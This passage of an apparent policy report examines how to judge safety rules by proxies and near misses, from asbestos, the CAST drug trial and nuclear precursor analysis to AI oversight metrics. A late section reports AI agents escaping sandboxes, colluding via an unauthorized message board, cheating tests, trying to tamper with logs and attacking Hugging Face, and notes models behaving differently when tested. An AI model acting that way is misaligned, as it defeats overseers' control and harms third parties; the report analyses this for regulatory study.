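*The Control of Asbestos Regulations 2012* (2022), an opinion from the Regulatory Policy Committee (RPC), which checks the evidence behind British government reviews, rated the second review fit for purpose. It reported costs of £12.4 billion over the century and benefits of £28.7 billion, based on the scenario in which all precautions stop. The gradual scenario's benefits of £10.6 billion are lower than the costs, but HSE warned in 2017 against comparing the two, because firms that kept some precautions would also keep paying for them. A fair comparison would include only the cost of the precautions that firms would drop, which neither review estimated.

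Both reviews also evaluated the whole system of asbestos control, because the 2012 regulations mostly re-enacted those of 2006 and HSE saw little use in isolating the effect of the small changes. Clyde & Co's *HSE consultation ‘Legislative and guidance proposals for the Control of Asbestos Regulations’* (2026) notes that HSE opened a consultation on changes in November 2025. If the five-year interval holds, the next review will fall in 2027, the earliest year in which disease from exposure under the regulations could be expected to appear.

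### When a proxy can replace the outcome

The fibre count was useful because HSE had reasons to believe that fewer fibres would mean fewer deaths. In medicine, researchers have formal standards for that kind of belief. The statistician Ross Prentice proposed the best-known criteria for a surrogate endpoint in 1989. In plain words, they are:

- the treatment changes the surrogate;
- the treatment changes the final outcome;
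- the surrogate predicts the final outcome;
- the surrogate accounts for the treatment's entire effect on the final outcome.

The last criterion is the hardest to meet. Treated and untreated patients with the same surrogate value should do equally well. If treated patients with a blood pressure of 130 have more strokes than untreated patients with the same blood pressure, the drug must also be affecting strokes in some other way.

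Researchers can check these criteria only if they have data on the final outcome, so somebody has to wait for the harm at least once. The surrogate saves time later, when regulators use it to judge similar treatments. A single trial is rarely large enough to show that a surrogate captures a treatment's full effect on the outcome, so statisticians also pool trials to see whether treatments with larger effects on the surrogate have larger effects on the outcome.

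Nobody has tested the fibre count in a trial of this kind, but it probably meets the fourth criterion, because keeping fibres out of people's lungs is almost the only way asbestos rules can prevent mesothelioma.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Cardiologists in the 1980s also thought they had a good surrogate. A heart attack can damage the heart's electrical system and cause extra beats in its main pumping chambers. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* describes the standard reasoning that these extra beats can turn into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm in which the heart stops pumping blood. Heart attack survivors with many extra beats were also more likely to die suddenly. Drugs such as encainide and flecainide suppressed the beats, so doctors expected the drugs to save lives.

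A pilot study with 500 patients showed that a large trial was feasible, but the pilot was too small to measure any effect on deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began enrolling patients at 27 centres in June 1987. These patients had survived a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra heartbeats an hour.

Patients first took a drug openly to find out whether it worked for them. To continue, they had to have at least 80 per cent fewer extra beats and 90 per cent fewer short runs of rapid beats, according to *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a summary from the trial's sponsor. By 30 March 1989 the investigators had recruited 2,309 patients and suppressed the arrhythmia in 1,727 (*Preliminary report*, 1989). They then randomly assigned those 1,727 to an active drug or a placebo, without telling the patients or their doctors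 which.

The drugs had therefore already improved the surrogate in everyone who entered the randomized comparison. The investigators stopped the encainide and flecainide arms early because too many treated patients were dying. Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991) reports that after an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo.

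| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

About 26 of the treated patients would have died at the placebo group's death rate, so the drugs probably caused about 37 deaths. Both drugs slow electrical signals in the heart. In a heart scarred by a heart attack, this can trigger the same rhythms doctors were trying to prevent.

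Extra beats predicted death, and the drugs suppressed those beats. But the surrogate failed Prentice's fourth criterion, because the drugs also affected survival in a way that a count of extra beats could not detect. Without the placebo group, doctors could easily have blamed the deaths on the original heart attacks.

The trial continued with a third drug, moricizine. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992), a journal article about both phases, explains that the investigators changed the entry rules to select patients at higher risk of serious arrhythmias. They also stopped this phase early, after more patients died in the first two weeks on moricizine than without it.

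*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* accepts the warning against giving flecainide to heart-attack survivors with weakened hearts, but argues that doctors went too far in extending that warning to other heart conditions that CAST had not studied. Evidence for or against a surrogate applies to particular treatments and patients.

### What happened after accelerated approval

Regulators still use surrogates because patients may die waiting for better evidence. Since 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been able to grant accelerated approval to a drug for a serious disease if the drug improves a surrogate that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The manufacturer must then run confirmatory trials. The programme grew out of the HIV epidemic, and the amount of virus in the blood turned out to be a good surrogate for the benefit of HIV drugs.

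The record for cancer drugs is weaker. Their makers usually measure a surrogate, such as how much tumours shrink or how long patients live before the disease gets worse. *Assessment of the Clinical Benefit of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Gyawali, Hey and Kesselheim, 2019) examined 93 uses of cancer drugs to which the FDA had granted accelerated approval. Confirmatory trials had found longer survival for 19 of them. For another 39, the trials had found an improvement in a surrogate, which in 19 cases was the same one that had justified the original approval.

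A later study by Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, covered 46 uses that the FDA had approved between 2013 and 2017. After more than five years, 20 had shown longer survival or better quality of life in a confirmatory trial. The FDA had nevertheless converted 29 of the 46 to regular approval.

The other drugs may still have been useful despite these results. Some trials were unfinished, and patients in a comparison group often switch to the new drug when their cancer gets worse, which can hide a difference in survival. The more general problem is that regulators sometimes accepted a second proxy as confirmation of the first. A legislature could make the same mistake if it renews an AI safety rule because an indicator has improved, without deciding what later evidence would confirm the indicator and who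 will collect it.

### Why a good proxy can stop working

Some proxies predict a harm without contributing to it. Heavy smokers often have yellow fingers, so yellow fingers predict lung cancer, but cleaning them does not prevent the disease. Asbestos fibres in the lungs are on the causal path to mesothelioma, so a rule that reduces them should reduce the disease. CAST shows that even a proxy that is plausibly on the causal path can mislead if the treatment causes the same harm in another way.

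A proxy can also fail because people start using it to judge performance. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical relationships tend to break down when authorities rely on them for control, which is now known as Goodhart's law. A proxy that tracked harm when nobody was trying to influence it may stop doing so once a firm's profits depend on it.

Volkswagen provided an extreme example. Regulators measured diesel emissions in laboratory tests, assuming that a car that did well there would also have low emissions on the road. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency revealed that the company had installed software that turned the pollution controls fully on only when it detected a test. In normal driving, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

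Firms can undermine a proxy without cheating. Suppose an AI company makes 100 code changes a day and employees review 60 of them for ten minutes each. A regulator then starts judging the company by the share of changes that a person has reviewed. The company responds by reviewing 95 changes for two minutes each. That share rises from 60 to 95 per cent, while total review time falls from 600 minutes to 190.

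The fibre count was less prone to this kind of distortion because HSE did not judge any firm by it. An employer who wanted to improve the national average would have had to reduce exposure. For AI, regulators could look for indicators that companies do not produce themselves, or audit a random sample of cases in depth to check whether the reported figure still measures what it used to.

### Indicators for slow AI harms

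Most of the many measures proposed for AI assess the system rather than its effects on the people it might harm. In *Measuring What Matters*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) reviewed 791 measures of whether AI systems follow ethical principles, from literature collected up to early 2024. They traced a chain from a property of the system to a hazard and then to a harm. Of the measures, 57 per cent assessed the model, 43 per cent its output and only 25 per cent how users interact with that output (a measure could count in more than one group). They also found little guidance on how bad a result should be before anyone changes the system.

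Slow harms such as dependence and loss of skill develop in users over months or years, so an assessment of the model alone will probably miss them. A benchmark score, for example, estimates what a model can do but does not measure what its users can still do without it.

Loss of skill currently has the best intermediate measure, at least in one branch of medicine. During a colonoscopy, doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced AI to help find adenomas. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of these patients in the three months before the introduction, and in 22.4 per cent in the three months after.

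*Adenoma Detection Rate and Risk of Colorectal Cancer and Death* (Corley et al., 2014) found that each additional percentage point in a doctor's adenoma detection rate was associated with a 3 per cent lower risk of cancer after the examination. If the same relationship held in Poland, a fall of six points would mean about a 20 per cent higher risk of cancer for patients examined without AI.

That estimate is uncertain for two reasons. The Polish study was observational, so a heavier workload or a change in the mix of patients might explain part of the fall. And Corley and colleagues compared different doctors, whose detection rates may reflect how careful they are in general, so a fall in one doctor's rate after using AI might carry a larger or smaller risk than their comparison suggests. Even so, a reviewer can track the detection rate years before any missed cancers appear.

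A convenient indicator can also improve while the outcome it is meant to track gets worse. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave some Turkish high-school students a chatbot to use while they practised mathematics. Students with a standard chatbot did 48 per cent better on the practice problems than students without one, but 17 per cent worse on a later exam taken unaided. An evaluator with only the practice scores would have concluded that the students were learning more. A version of the chatbot designed to give hints largely avoided the loss.

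Researchers have measured loneliness and emotional dependence over a few weeks to study companion chatbots, which the EU has decided to monitor. Fang and colleagues (2025) followed 981 people for four weeks in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. Those who used a chatbot more each day tended to report more loneliness and dependence and less contact with other people. The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and conversation, but participants chose how long to talk, so heavy use may have made people lonelier, or lonely people may have used the chatbot more.

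In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing cause and effect by randomly varying how strongly a model behaved as if it wanted a relationship with the user, in trials with about 3,500 people. Over four weeks, participants enjoyed the more relationship-seeking models less, yet showed growing signs of attachment to them. A month of frequent use did not clearly benefit their mental or social health.

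These attachment scores may be early signs of a serious harm, or they may fade as the novelty wears off. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same people for years and record outcomes such as lost friendships, depression and self-harm. Until they do, we won't know whether a rule that lowers dependence scores also makes those outcomes less common.

### Measuring human oversight of AI research

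AI companies increasingly use AI for their own research and development. People could gradually lose the ability to supervise this work even if no single decision looks dangerous. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight the work needs and how much it gets. Automation could widen the gap if researchers lose their detailed knowledge of the code, or if AI produces more work than they can check. It could also narrow the gap by freeing researchers from routine tasks and providing better monitoring tools.

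Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics to track these changes.

| Proposed metric | What it is meant to indicate |
|---|---|
| AI performance on research tasks | Potential for automation; pace of AI progress |
| AI performance compared with people and mixed teams | Potential for automation; whether human involvement still helps |
| Share of deliberate sabotage attempts that oversight systems catch | Capacity for oversight |
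| Tests for misaligned behaviour, such as sabotage or cheating | Need for oversight |
| Reduction in the computing needed for a given performance | Pace of AI progress |
| Staff views on AI use and productivity | Extent of automation; help with oversight |
| AI involvement in high-stakes decisions | Extent of automation; oversight needed and achieved |
| How researchers spend their time | Time spent on oversight |
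| Defects in AI-generated work, by level of oversight | The oversight gap itself |
| Real incidents in which AI subverts research | Need for oversight |
| Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Extent of automation; capacity for oversight |
| How companies divide computing between activities | Extent of automation |
| Computing as a share of research spending | Extent of automation |
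| Actions that AI may take without human approval | Extent of automation; need for oversight |

The case for these metrics rests on reasoning about how automation might affect oversight. None has yet passed the kind of test Prentice described, in which a metric is checked against a later harm. Such a test would require records from many companies or teams, with the metric measured before the harm, and most companies would have to start collecting the data. Chan and colleagues say no single metric tracks automation or its effects perfectly, and they recommend using several together.

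Some of the metrics would be vulnerable to Goodhart's law. For example, a company could shorten its list of actions that AI may take without approval while its staff approve every request automatically. Chan and colleagues also warn that tests for misaligned behaviour could underestimate the problem, because frontier models increasingly recognize when they are being tested and behave differently.

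The rate of defects in AI-generated work is the metric closest to actual harm. It counts errors in real code and analyses, including those that human reviewers missed. Chan and colleagues rate it the most laborious of the oversight metrics for companies to track, and suggest starting with researchers' time, permission lists and AI involvement in high-stakes decisions.

Companies that did collect defect rates could use them to test metrics that are easier to collect, such as review time. If teams that cut their review time in one quarter had serious defects more often in the next, a fall in review time would be a credible early warning. Randomly assigning similar tasks to different levels of review would provide stronger evidence, since teams that cut back on review may also have harder work or less experienced staff. Defects appear within weeks or months, so researchers would not have to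 wait decades for results the way asbestos researchers did. However, a link between review time and defects would not show how often a defect leads to a catastrophe.

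## Near misses and precursors

Near misses are more common than disasters, so a reviewer can learn more from them in the same number of years. In the hypothetical case, where a rule halves a base rate of one catastrophe in 20 years, five years without a catastrophe give a likelihood ratio of only 1.13. If each precursor has a one in 80 chance of becoming a catastrophe, the reviewer would expect 20 precursors in five years without the rule and ten with it. Observing exactly ten would give a likelihood ratio of about 21.5, enough to raise the reviewer's confidence that the rule works from 50 to 96 per cent.

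The calculation assumes that firms report every precursor, that the one-in-80 figure is right, and that the rule does not change it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has estimated such figures for reactors since 1979.

### How the nuclear programme works

In September 1977 a relief valve at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio opened nine times and then stuck open. Eighteen months later a valve of the same type stuck open at Three Mile Island, and part of the core melted. The NRC started its Accident Sequence Precursor programme a few months after that accident, and has since estimated that the Ohio event had about a one in 1,000 chance of damaging the core. According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), the programme's main aim has always been to estimate the risk from all operating plants together, which makes it useful for judging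 regulation as well as individual plants.

The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) sets out the procedure. Plant operators must send the NRC a report when certain things go wrong. A contractor, Idaho National Laboratory, compares each report with a list of criteria, such as a loss of outside power or the failure of a safety system, and screens out about 85 per cent of them. An analyst reviews the rest and drops those in which, for example, the damaged equipment could still have done its job.

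For each event that remains, the analyst uses a computer model of that plant, which links combinations of equipment failures and human errors to core damage. The analyst sets everything that failed in the real event as failed in the model and leaves everything else at its usual probability of failure, even if it worked that day. The model then gives the probability that enough of the remaining equipment would have failed to damage the core. If a safety system was out of order but was not needed, the analyst instead calculates how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted.

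A second analyst checks the result, and the plant's owner has 30 days to comment on any event that qualifies as a precursor. The NRC uses three thresholds.

| Probability of core damage | NRC's term | Example |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 in 1,000,000 | Precursor | South Texas 1, 2024: loss of outside power (4 in 1,000,000) |
| At least 1 in 10,000 | Important precursor | Duane Arnold, 2020: windstorm (8 in 10,000) |
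| At least 1 in 1,000 | Significant precursor | Davis-Besse, 2002: corroded reactor lid and other faults (6 in 1,000) |

For events that shut a reactor down, the lowest threshold can be somewhat higher, depending on the plant.

### The storm at Duane Arnold

On 10 August 2020 a derecho, a long-lived and violent windstorm, hit the Duane Arnold nuclear plant in Iowa while it was running at 82 per cent power. The wind damaged all six outside power sources. The reactor shut down automatically, and two emergency diesel generators supplied electricity until outside power returned about 25 hours later. Debris clogged a strainer in one generator's cooling water supply, but operators bypassed the strainer and the generator kept running.

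NRC's *Loss of Offsite Power caused by High Winds during Derecho* (2021) treated the loss of power, the clogged strainer and a fire pump that was out for maintenance as certain, and assumed that nobody could restore outside power within 12 hours. Both generators had worked, but the model still gave them their usual chance of failing. The estimated probability of core damage was 8 in 10,000. About 35 per cent of that came from the most likely route, in which both generators and both high-pressure cooling systems fail and no power is restored in the first half-hour.

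Inspectors found no significant violations in connection with the derecho at the Duane Arnold Energy Center (DAEC). NRC's *Public Meeting on Risk Insights Associated with DAEC Derecho* points out that the event was comparatively dangerous even though the emergency systems still worked and nobody had broken a rule. It was one of the two most dangerous events at American reactors between 2015 and 2024, and a reviewer who counted only violations would have missed it.

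The analysis also includes an estimate of what would have happened without the rule, which evaluators of safety rules rarely have. After Fukushima, the NRC ordered plants to prepare for a long loss of power, and they bought portable pumps and generators to comply. The analyst ran the Duane Arnold model again without counting this equipment, and the probability of core damage rose to 7.8 in 1,000, almost ten times the figure with the equipment. On those figures, the order reduced the probability of core damage in this one storm by about 7 in 1,000.

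Staff at Duane Arnold never had to use the portable equipment, so the estimate depends entirely on how the NRC modelled that equipment. Without reliable failure data, the analyst assumed that it was three times as likely to fail as permanent equipment. The probabilities of staff making mistakes while setting it up were placeholders that the model's developers thought reasonable. Multiplying those probabilities by five raised the overall result by 135 per cent. The equipment almost certainly reduced the risk, but the factor of ten is much less certain.

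### What the precursor record shows about regulation

Nuclear plants sent the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) 165 event reports in 2024, and the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists ten precursors for that year. One generator fault at the Susquehanna plant appears twice because the generator served two reactors, so even in a mature system the count depends on what is treated as one event.

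The programme recorded 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the fewest in any ten-year period since it began. Two of them accounted for about 65 per cent of the total risk, which is not visible from the count alone. The NRC also publishes an index that adds up the risk of all precursors.

The NRC found no rising trend in the decade and took this as a sign that its oversight remained effective, but that inference is weak. If the true rate had fallen by a fifth, from an expected 41 precursors in the first five years to 33 in the last five, the difference of eight would be smaller than the typical chance variation in such a difference, about nine. A rise of the same size would also be hard to detect. Even if the true rate was flat, that would not show what it would have been under weaker oversight.

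The longer record is more informative because it shows a fall in significant precursors that is too large for chance to plausibly explain. The NRC lists more than 30 in the 1970s, 12 in the 1980s, three in the 1990s and one since then, at Davis-Besse in 2002. The number fell even though more reactors were operating in the 1990s than in the 1970s. Reactors very probably became safer, although changes in how analysts model and select events may account for part of the fall. The record cannot show how much of the improvement came from regulation rather than from better equipment or from operators who learned from Three Mile Island.

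### Barriers that share a cause

Suppose ten events each leave two barriers between a fault and a disaster, and each barrier has a 0.1 chance of failing. If the barriers fail independently, the chance that both fail is 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01, so the expected number of disasters across the ten events is 0.1. If the events occurred over five years, the implied rate is one disaster every 50 years.

Two barriers are often not independent, because one cause can disable both. A flood may reach two pumps, or one badly trained technician may service them. Each barrier in the following table still fails a tenth of the time, but the share of those failures that comes from a common cause varies.

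| Share of a barrier's failures that disable both | Chance that both fail | Expected disasters from ten events |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 0.10 |
| One in ten | 1.8% | 0.18 |
| Half | 5.3% | 0.53 |
| All | 10% | 1.00 |

An inspector who tested each barrier separately would measure a 10 per cent failure rate in every row and could not tell a safe system from one ten times as dangerous. The inspector would have to test the barriers together or look for shared causes of failure.

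At Duane Arnold, the debris that blocked one generator's strainer was also building up in the other's, where the pressure difference reached 11 pounds per square inch against a limit of 15. The NRC therefore replaced the model's usual strainer figures with figures for environmental causes, under which about one in eight blockages affects both strainers at once.

### Which small events predict large ones

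A small event is useful for estimating the risk of a disaster only if the two share causes. On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. Some of it escaped through a vent stack and the vapour ignited. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180.

Worker injury rates at BP's American refineries had been falling. In 2007, a panel chaired by former secretary of state James Baker concluded that the company had mistaken this decline for evidence of good process safety, which means controlling the risk of fires, explosions and toxic releases. Injury rates mostly reflect accidents such as falls and cuts. A refinery can prevent many of these with handrails and gloves while its alarms and pressure-relief systems deteriorate.

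Better indicators were available. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigated the explosion, found that the same vent stack had released flammable material in eight earlier serious incidents. Liquid had also risen too high in the tower during most previous start-ups. These events were precursors because they included some of the steps that led to the explosion.

BP's reliance on injury rates reflected an old idea. Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company, claimed in 1931 that for every major injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents with no injury. Safety managers drew the figures as a triangle, and many concluded that fewer small accidents at the base would lead to fewer deaths at the top. Critics such as the safety consultant Fred Manuele object that nobody can check the ratio, because Heinrich's original records are unavailable, and that deaths often have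 different causes from minor injuries.

The triangle does have some support. In a 2018 study of more than 25,000 American mining establishments, Patrick Yorio and Susan Moore found that those with more minor incidents were more likely to have a death. A badly run mine probably has more accidents of every kind. But a pattern across mines does not mean that preventing minor accidents within one mine will prevent deaths there. Suppose a refinery has 300 slips and three vapour releases a year. New handrails that halve the slips would cut total incidents by almost half without changing the risk of an explosion.

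A reviewer of an AI law could make BP's mistake by counting a chatbot's false or offensive answers, which are common and easy to collect. A fall in that count might reflect better management in general, but it would be poor evidence about whether a model could escape its developer's control.

### How a past event could have turned out worse

The NRC can calculate how close an event came to core damage because it has a model of every plant. Without such a model, an analyst can still consider how a past event might have ended differently. In *Counterfactual Disaster Risk Analysis*, Gordon Woo asks what change in circumstances would have pushed an event that caused little or no damage towards disaster, and how likely that change was.

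In December 1994, Algerian hijackers planned to destroy the Eiffel Tower with a passenger jet. An informant revealed the plan to French intelligence, and commandos stormed the plane. Woo estimates that the informant had at least a 10 per cent chance of failing, in which case the authorities might have let the plane fly to Paris. Aviation authorities left their rules on hijacking unchanged because the tower was unharmed. Woo argues that a successful attack would have led them to revise those rules years before September 2001.

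The method can also correct a base rate. Before 1995, the Soufrière Hills volcano on the Caribbean island of Montserrat had last erupted in 1630, and the standard catalogue of volcanoes listed only that eruption. One eruption in 365 years suggests an annual probability of about 0.3 per cent. But the volcano had also been restless in the 1890s, the 1930s and the 1960s, and Woo treats these periods as possible failed eruptions. His formula is

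annual probability of eruption = periods of unrest per year × probability that unrest leads to an eruption

Three periods of volcanic unrest in a century give a rate of 0.03 a year. Woo estimates the annual probability of an eruption at about 1 per cent, which implies that about a third of such periods would lead to an eruption. The volcano erupted in 1995, and by 1997 it had destroyed the island's capital. The catalogue recorded eruptions accurately but omitted the periods of unrest, which were the most important evidence.

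Woo's approach can show that a precaution was justified as well as reveal a danger. In 1976 the authorities on Guadeloupe evacuated a large area around a volcano, but the major eruption they feared never came, and critics long called the evacuation unnecessary. A later team estimated how likely that eruption had been, given what people could have known at the time. Woo reports that the danger was high enough to justify the evacuation. A reviewer faces the same sort of question when a safety rule has been very burdensome and no disaster has followed.

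The main weakness is the second question. Woo does not derive the 10 per cent chance that the informant would have failed, and another analyst could defend 2 per cent or 40. Hindsight also affects which changes people think of. An estimate made before the outcome is more credible. In 2004, for example, forecasters at one stage gave Hurricane Ivan a 25 per cent chance of hitting New Orleans as an extreme storm. Ivan turned away, and Hurricane Katrina flooded the city the next year.

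Analysts who imagine only how near misses could have ended worse will also exaggerate the danger. Some disasters happened through bad luck and could easily have been near misses, so a fair estimate has to give them less weight too.

### When better reporting looks like worse safety

The number of reported near misses depends on how many happen and on the share that staff report. Suppose a new rule reduces near misses at a group of firms from 200 to 150 a year and also makes staff more willing to report them, so that the reported share rises from 20 to 60 per cent. Reports would more than double, from 40 to 90 a year, even though near misses fell by a quarter.

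When reporting brings punishment, reports can fall even as near misses rise. If near misses rise from 200 to 250 but the share reported falls from 20 to 10 per cent, reports drop from 40 to 25. A legislator who compared the two cases by their report counts would judge the wrong rule to be the better one.

Auditors can estimate the share of near misses that goes unreported. In the first example, they might search a random sample of the firms' own records and find 50 near misses. If only ten of those appear in the official reports, the reported share is about 20 per cent, and 40 reports imply 200 near misses. If a later audit finds that 30 of 50 appear, the share is 60 per cent, and 90 reports imply 150. The method works only if unreported near misses are as likely as reported ones to appear in the firms' records. A near miss that nobody noticed, or that someone deleted from the logs, will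 be absent from both, so the true total will be higher than the estimate.

Regulators can also limit the reporter's discretion. A rule that requires a report whenever an emergency generator fails to start leaves less room for argument than one that requires a report of anything "serious". Even so, firms may miss or withhold reportable events. The operator of the Waterford plant in Louisiana filed no event report for a generator failure that was one of the NRC's ten precursors for 2024. The NRC included it on the basis of an inspection.

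American aviation encourages people to report safety problems by reducing their fear of punishment. NASA, which has no power to punish anyone, collects confidential reports from pilots and others, and the aviation regulator usually waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly. Voluntary reporting of this kind is good at revealing new hazards but is a poor measure of how common they are, because nobody knows what share of events people report.

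Reviewers have to divide even a complete count of near misses by exposure, as they do with harms. For AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own with software tools, a regulator could ask developers how many hours the agents ran and what kinds of system they could reach. Total hours alone would be misleading, because an agent that can only edit a document has few chances to cause a dangerous near miss.

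### The AI incidents of 2026

In July 2026, several models that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 26 August, OpenAI and two outside research groups published reports on the attack. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) summarizes the reports and the questions that OpenAI had left unanswered.

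The outside investigators came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Three people worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI removed nothing important to the investigators' conclusions, except where that report says so.

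In a post, Ryan Greenblatt (2026) describes about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in separate sandboxes, or closed-off computing environments, but communicated through an unauthorized message board. Within four hours they had found a general way of cheating on the test. They then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept the cheats, including by attempting to tamper with logs.

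The attack did breach Hugging Face, but it was at most a precursor to the catastrophes that California's law defines, since it killed nobody and its known damage was far below $1 billion. An analyst following the NRC's procedure would treat several failures as given. The agents' isolation from each other and from outside systems failed. OpenAI's monitoring did not stop the attack, and Hugging Face disclosed it four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents.

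The remaining steps are difficult to estimate. To cause a catastrophe, agents like these might have had to reach a system that lives depend on, defeat its protections and avoid being stopped in time. If an analyst thinks each step has a probability between 0.1 and 0.5, the probability of all three lies between 0.001 and 0.125, a factor of 125. At Duane Arnold, the NRC's range ran from one in 10,000 to one in 500, a factor of 20, even though its analysts had decades of data on pumps and generators.

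The chance of a more harmful attack depends largely on why the agents attacked. If they were only pursuing a better test score, they had no reason to attack a hospital or a power station, and the chance that they would go on to do so may have been very low. But Hugging Face had done nothing to become a target either, and agents that will break into whatever stands between them and a score could break into a system where the harm would be greater. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot" and suggested that it might be the last. That is one informed person's judgement, and the investigation did not estimate a probability of catastrophe.

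The sandboxes also show how a shared cause can defeat many barriers at once. If agents can escape only one at a time, 1,200 separate sandboxes limit the harm from each escape. A common message board removed that protection for all of them. Treating the incident as 1,200 independent failures would therefore be as misleading as treating it as a single agent's mistake.

AI investigators can rerun the same models in similar conditions, changing one safeguard at a time and recording how often things turn out worse, whereas nuclear investigators cannot repeat a storm. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside investigators to be able to do this, and to have complete transcripts, interviews with staff and a way to search the training data for similar behaviour. If 100 reruns produced no worse outcome, the rule of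 three would put the upper limit on the rate of worse outcomes at about 3 per cent, but only for conditions like those in the reruns.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, also disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured security tests, Anadolu Agency reported at the end of July. The tests dated back to April. A reviewer who counted incidents by disclosure date would see a cluster in July, although some of them happened months earlier. The attention to Hugging Face may also have encouraged companies to search their records.

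### What databases and reporting laws capture

Public databases are the most obvious source for counting AI incidents. The AI Incident Database, which the Partnership on AI set up, held more than 2,000 reports when Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues wrote *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024). They found that this database and similar ones covered tangible harms from AI systems already in use, but left out near misses and vulnerabilities. Such databases can help a reviewer find examples of common harms, but the number of entries also depends on how many people use AI and how often somebody writes about what went wrong.

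Kolt and colleagues propose that developers report near misses, along with test results and evidence of dangerous capabilities, to governments, other developers and independent experts. To give developers a reason to take part, only those that contribute information would receive it from others. That might get them to share lessons about safeguards, but they would still have an incentive to leave out the most embarrassing cases, so a regulator would still need audits.

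The laws now in force generally apply only after harm has occurred. California's SB 53 requires developers to report a loss of control over a frontier model if it causes death or bodily injury. The Hugging Face attack caused neither. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tampering with logs might qualify, but the company itself would first judge whether it does, and its lawyers could argue that it does not.

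The EU AI Act has a similar gap. It defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. An agent that escapes but causes none of these harms falls outside the definition, even if it came close to causing one. The act also exempts much of the research and testing that developers do before a model goes on the market, so some incidents inside laboratories may not be reportable.

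In California, Governor Newsom has asked for a wider definition of critical safety incidents. Random Lengths News reports that his executive order of 18 September 2026 gave state officials and outside experts two months to recommend changes to the law. One proposal would extend the definition to losses of control such as the Hugging Face attack. Another would have independent organisations work inside the laboratories and audit them regularly, which could help reveal incidents that a company had missed or kept quiet. The order does not itself change the definition, which is part of the law.

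A wider definition would be more useful to a reviewer if it named observable events. For example, the law could require a report whenever an agent leaves its test environment, enters another organisation's system without permission or alters the records of its own activity, whether or not anyone is hurt. This would leave companies less to interpret, and auditors could check the companies' logs for the same events.

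There are no official state figures yet. The New York and Illinois laws take effect in 2027, and SB 53 requires California's Office of Emergency Services to publish anonymized summaries of incidents only from that year. Under California's present definition, the number of incidents may well be zero or close to it, and a reviewer would then learn little more from it than from the absence of catastrophes. If California widens the definition, the number will probably rise at once because more events count. Reporting incidents separately under the old and new definitions would let a reviewer see how much of the rise came from the change in the law.

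## Tests and trials of safeguards

Developers test frontier models before release, so a reviewer will usually have test results long before there are enough incidents to count. Laws such as the EU AI Act make some of this testing compulsory. Testers can also switch a safeguard off and run the same test again, which nobody can do with a law.

In a capability evaluation, researchers give a model tasks, such as questions about experiments that have gone wrong, and score its answers. A benchmark is a fixed, shared set of test items. In a red-team exercise, people or other AI models act as attackers and try to get harmful answers past the safeguards. In a human uplift trial, researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without AI to measure what it helps people achieve.

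| Test | Link in the chain from rule to harm | What a reviewer must still assume |
|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluation | The hazard before safeguards | People could get the same performance out of the model and act on it |
| Red-team exercise | Whether the firm's safeguards reduce the hazard | Real attackers resemble the testers |
| Human uplift trial | Whether the hazard brings people closer to causing harm | The participants, tasks and models resemble those in a real attack |

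Not all organisations mean the same thing by "uplift". *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a workshop paper that proposes standards for these trials, notes that OpenAI has used the word for differences between versions of a model, while RAND uses it for changes in what people can do. A reviewer comparing two organisations' uplift figures might therefore be looking at measures of different things.

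### What a clean result is worth

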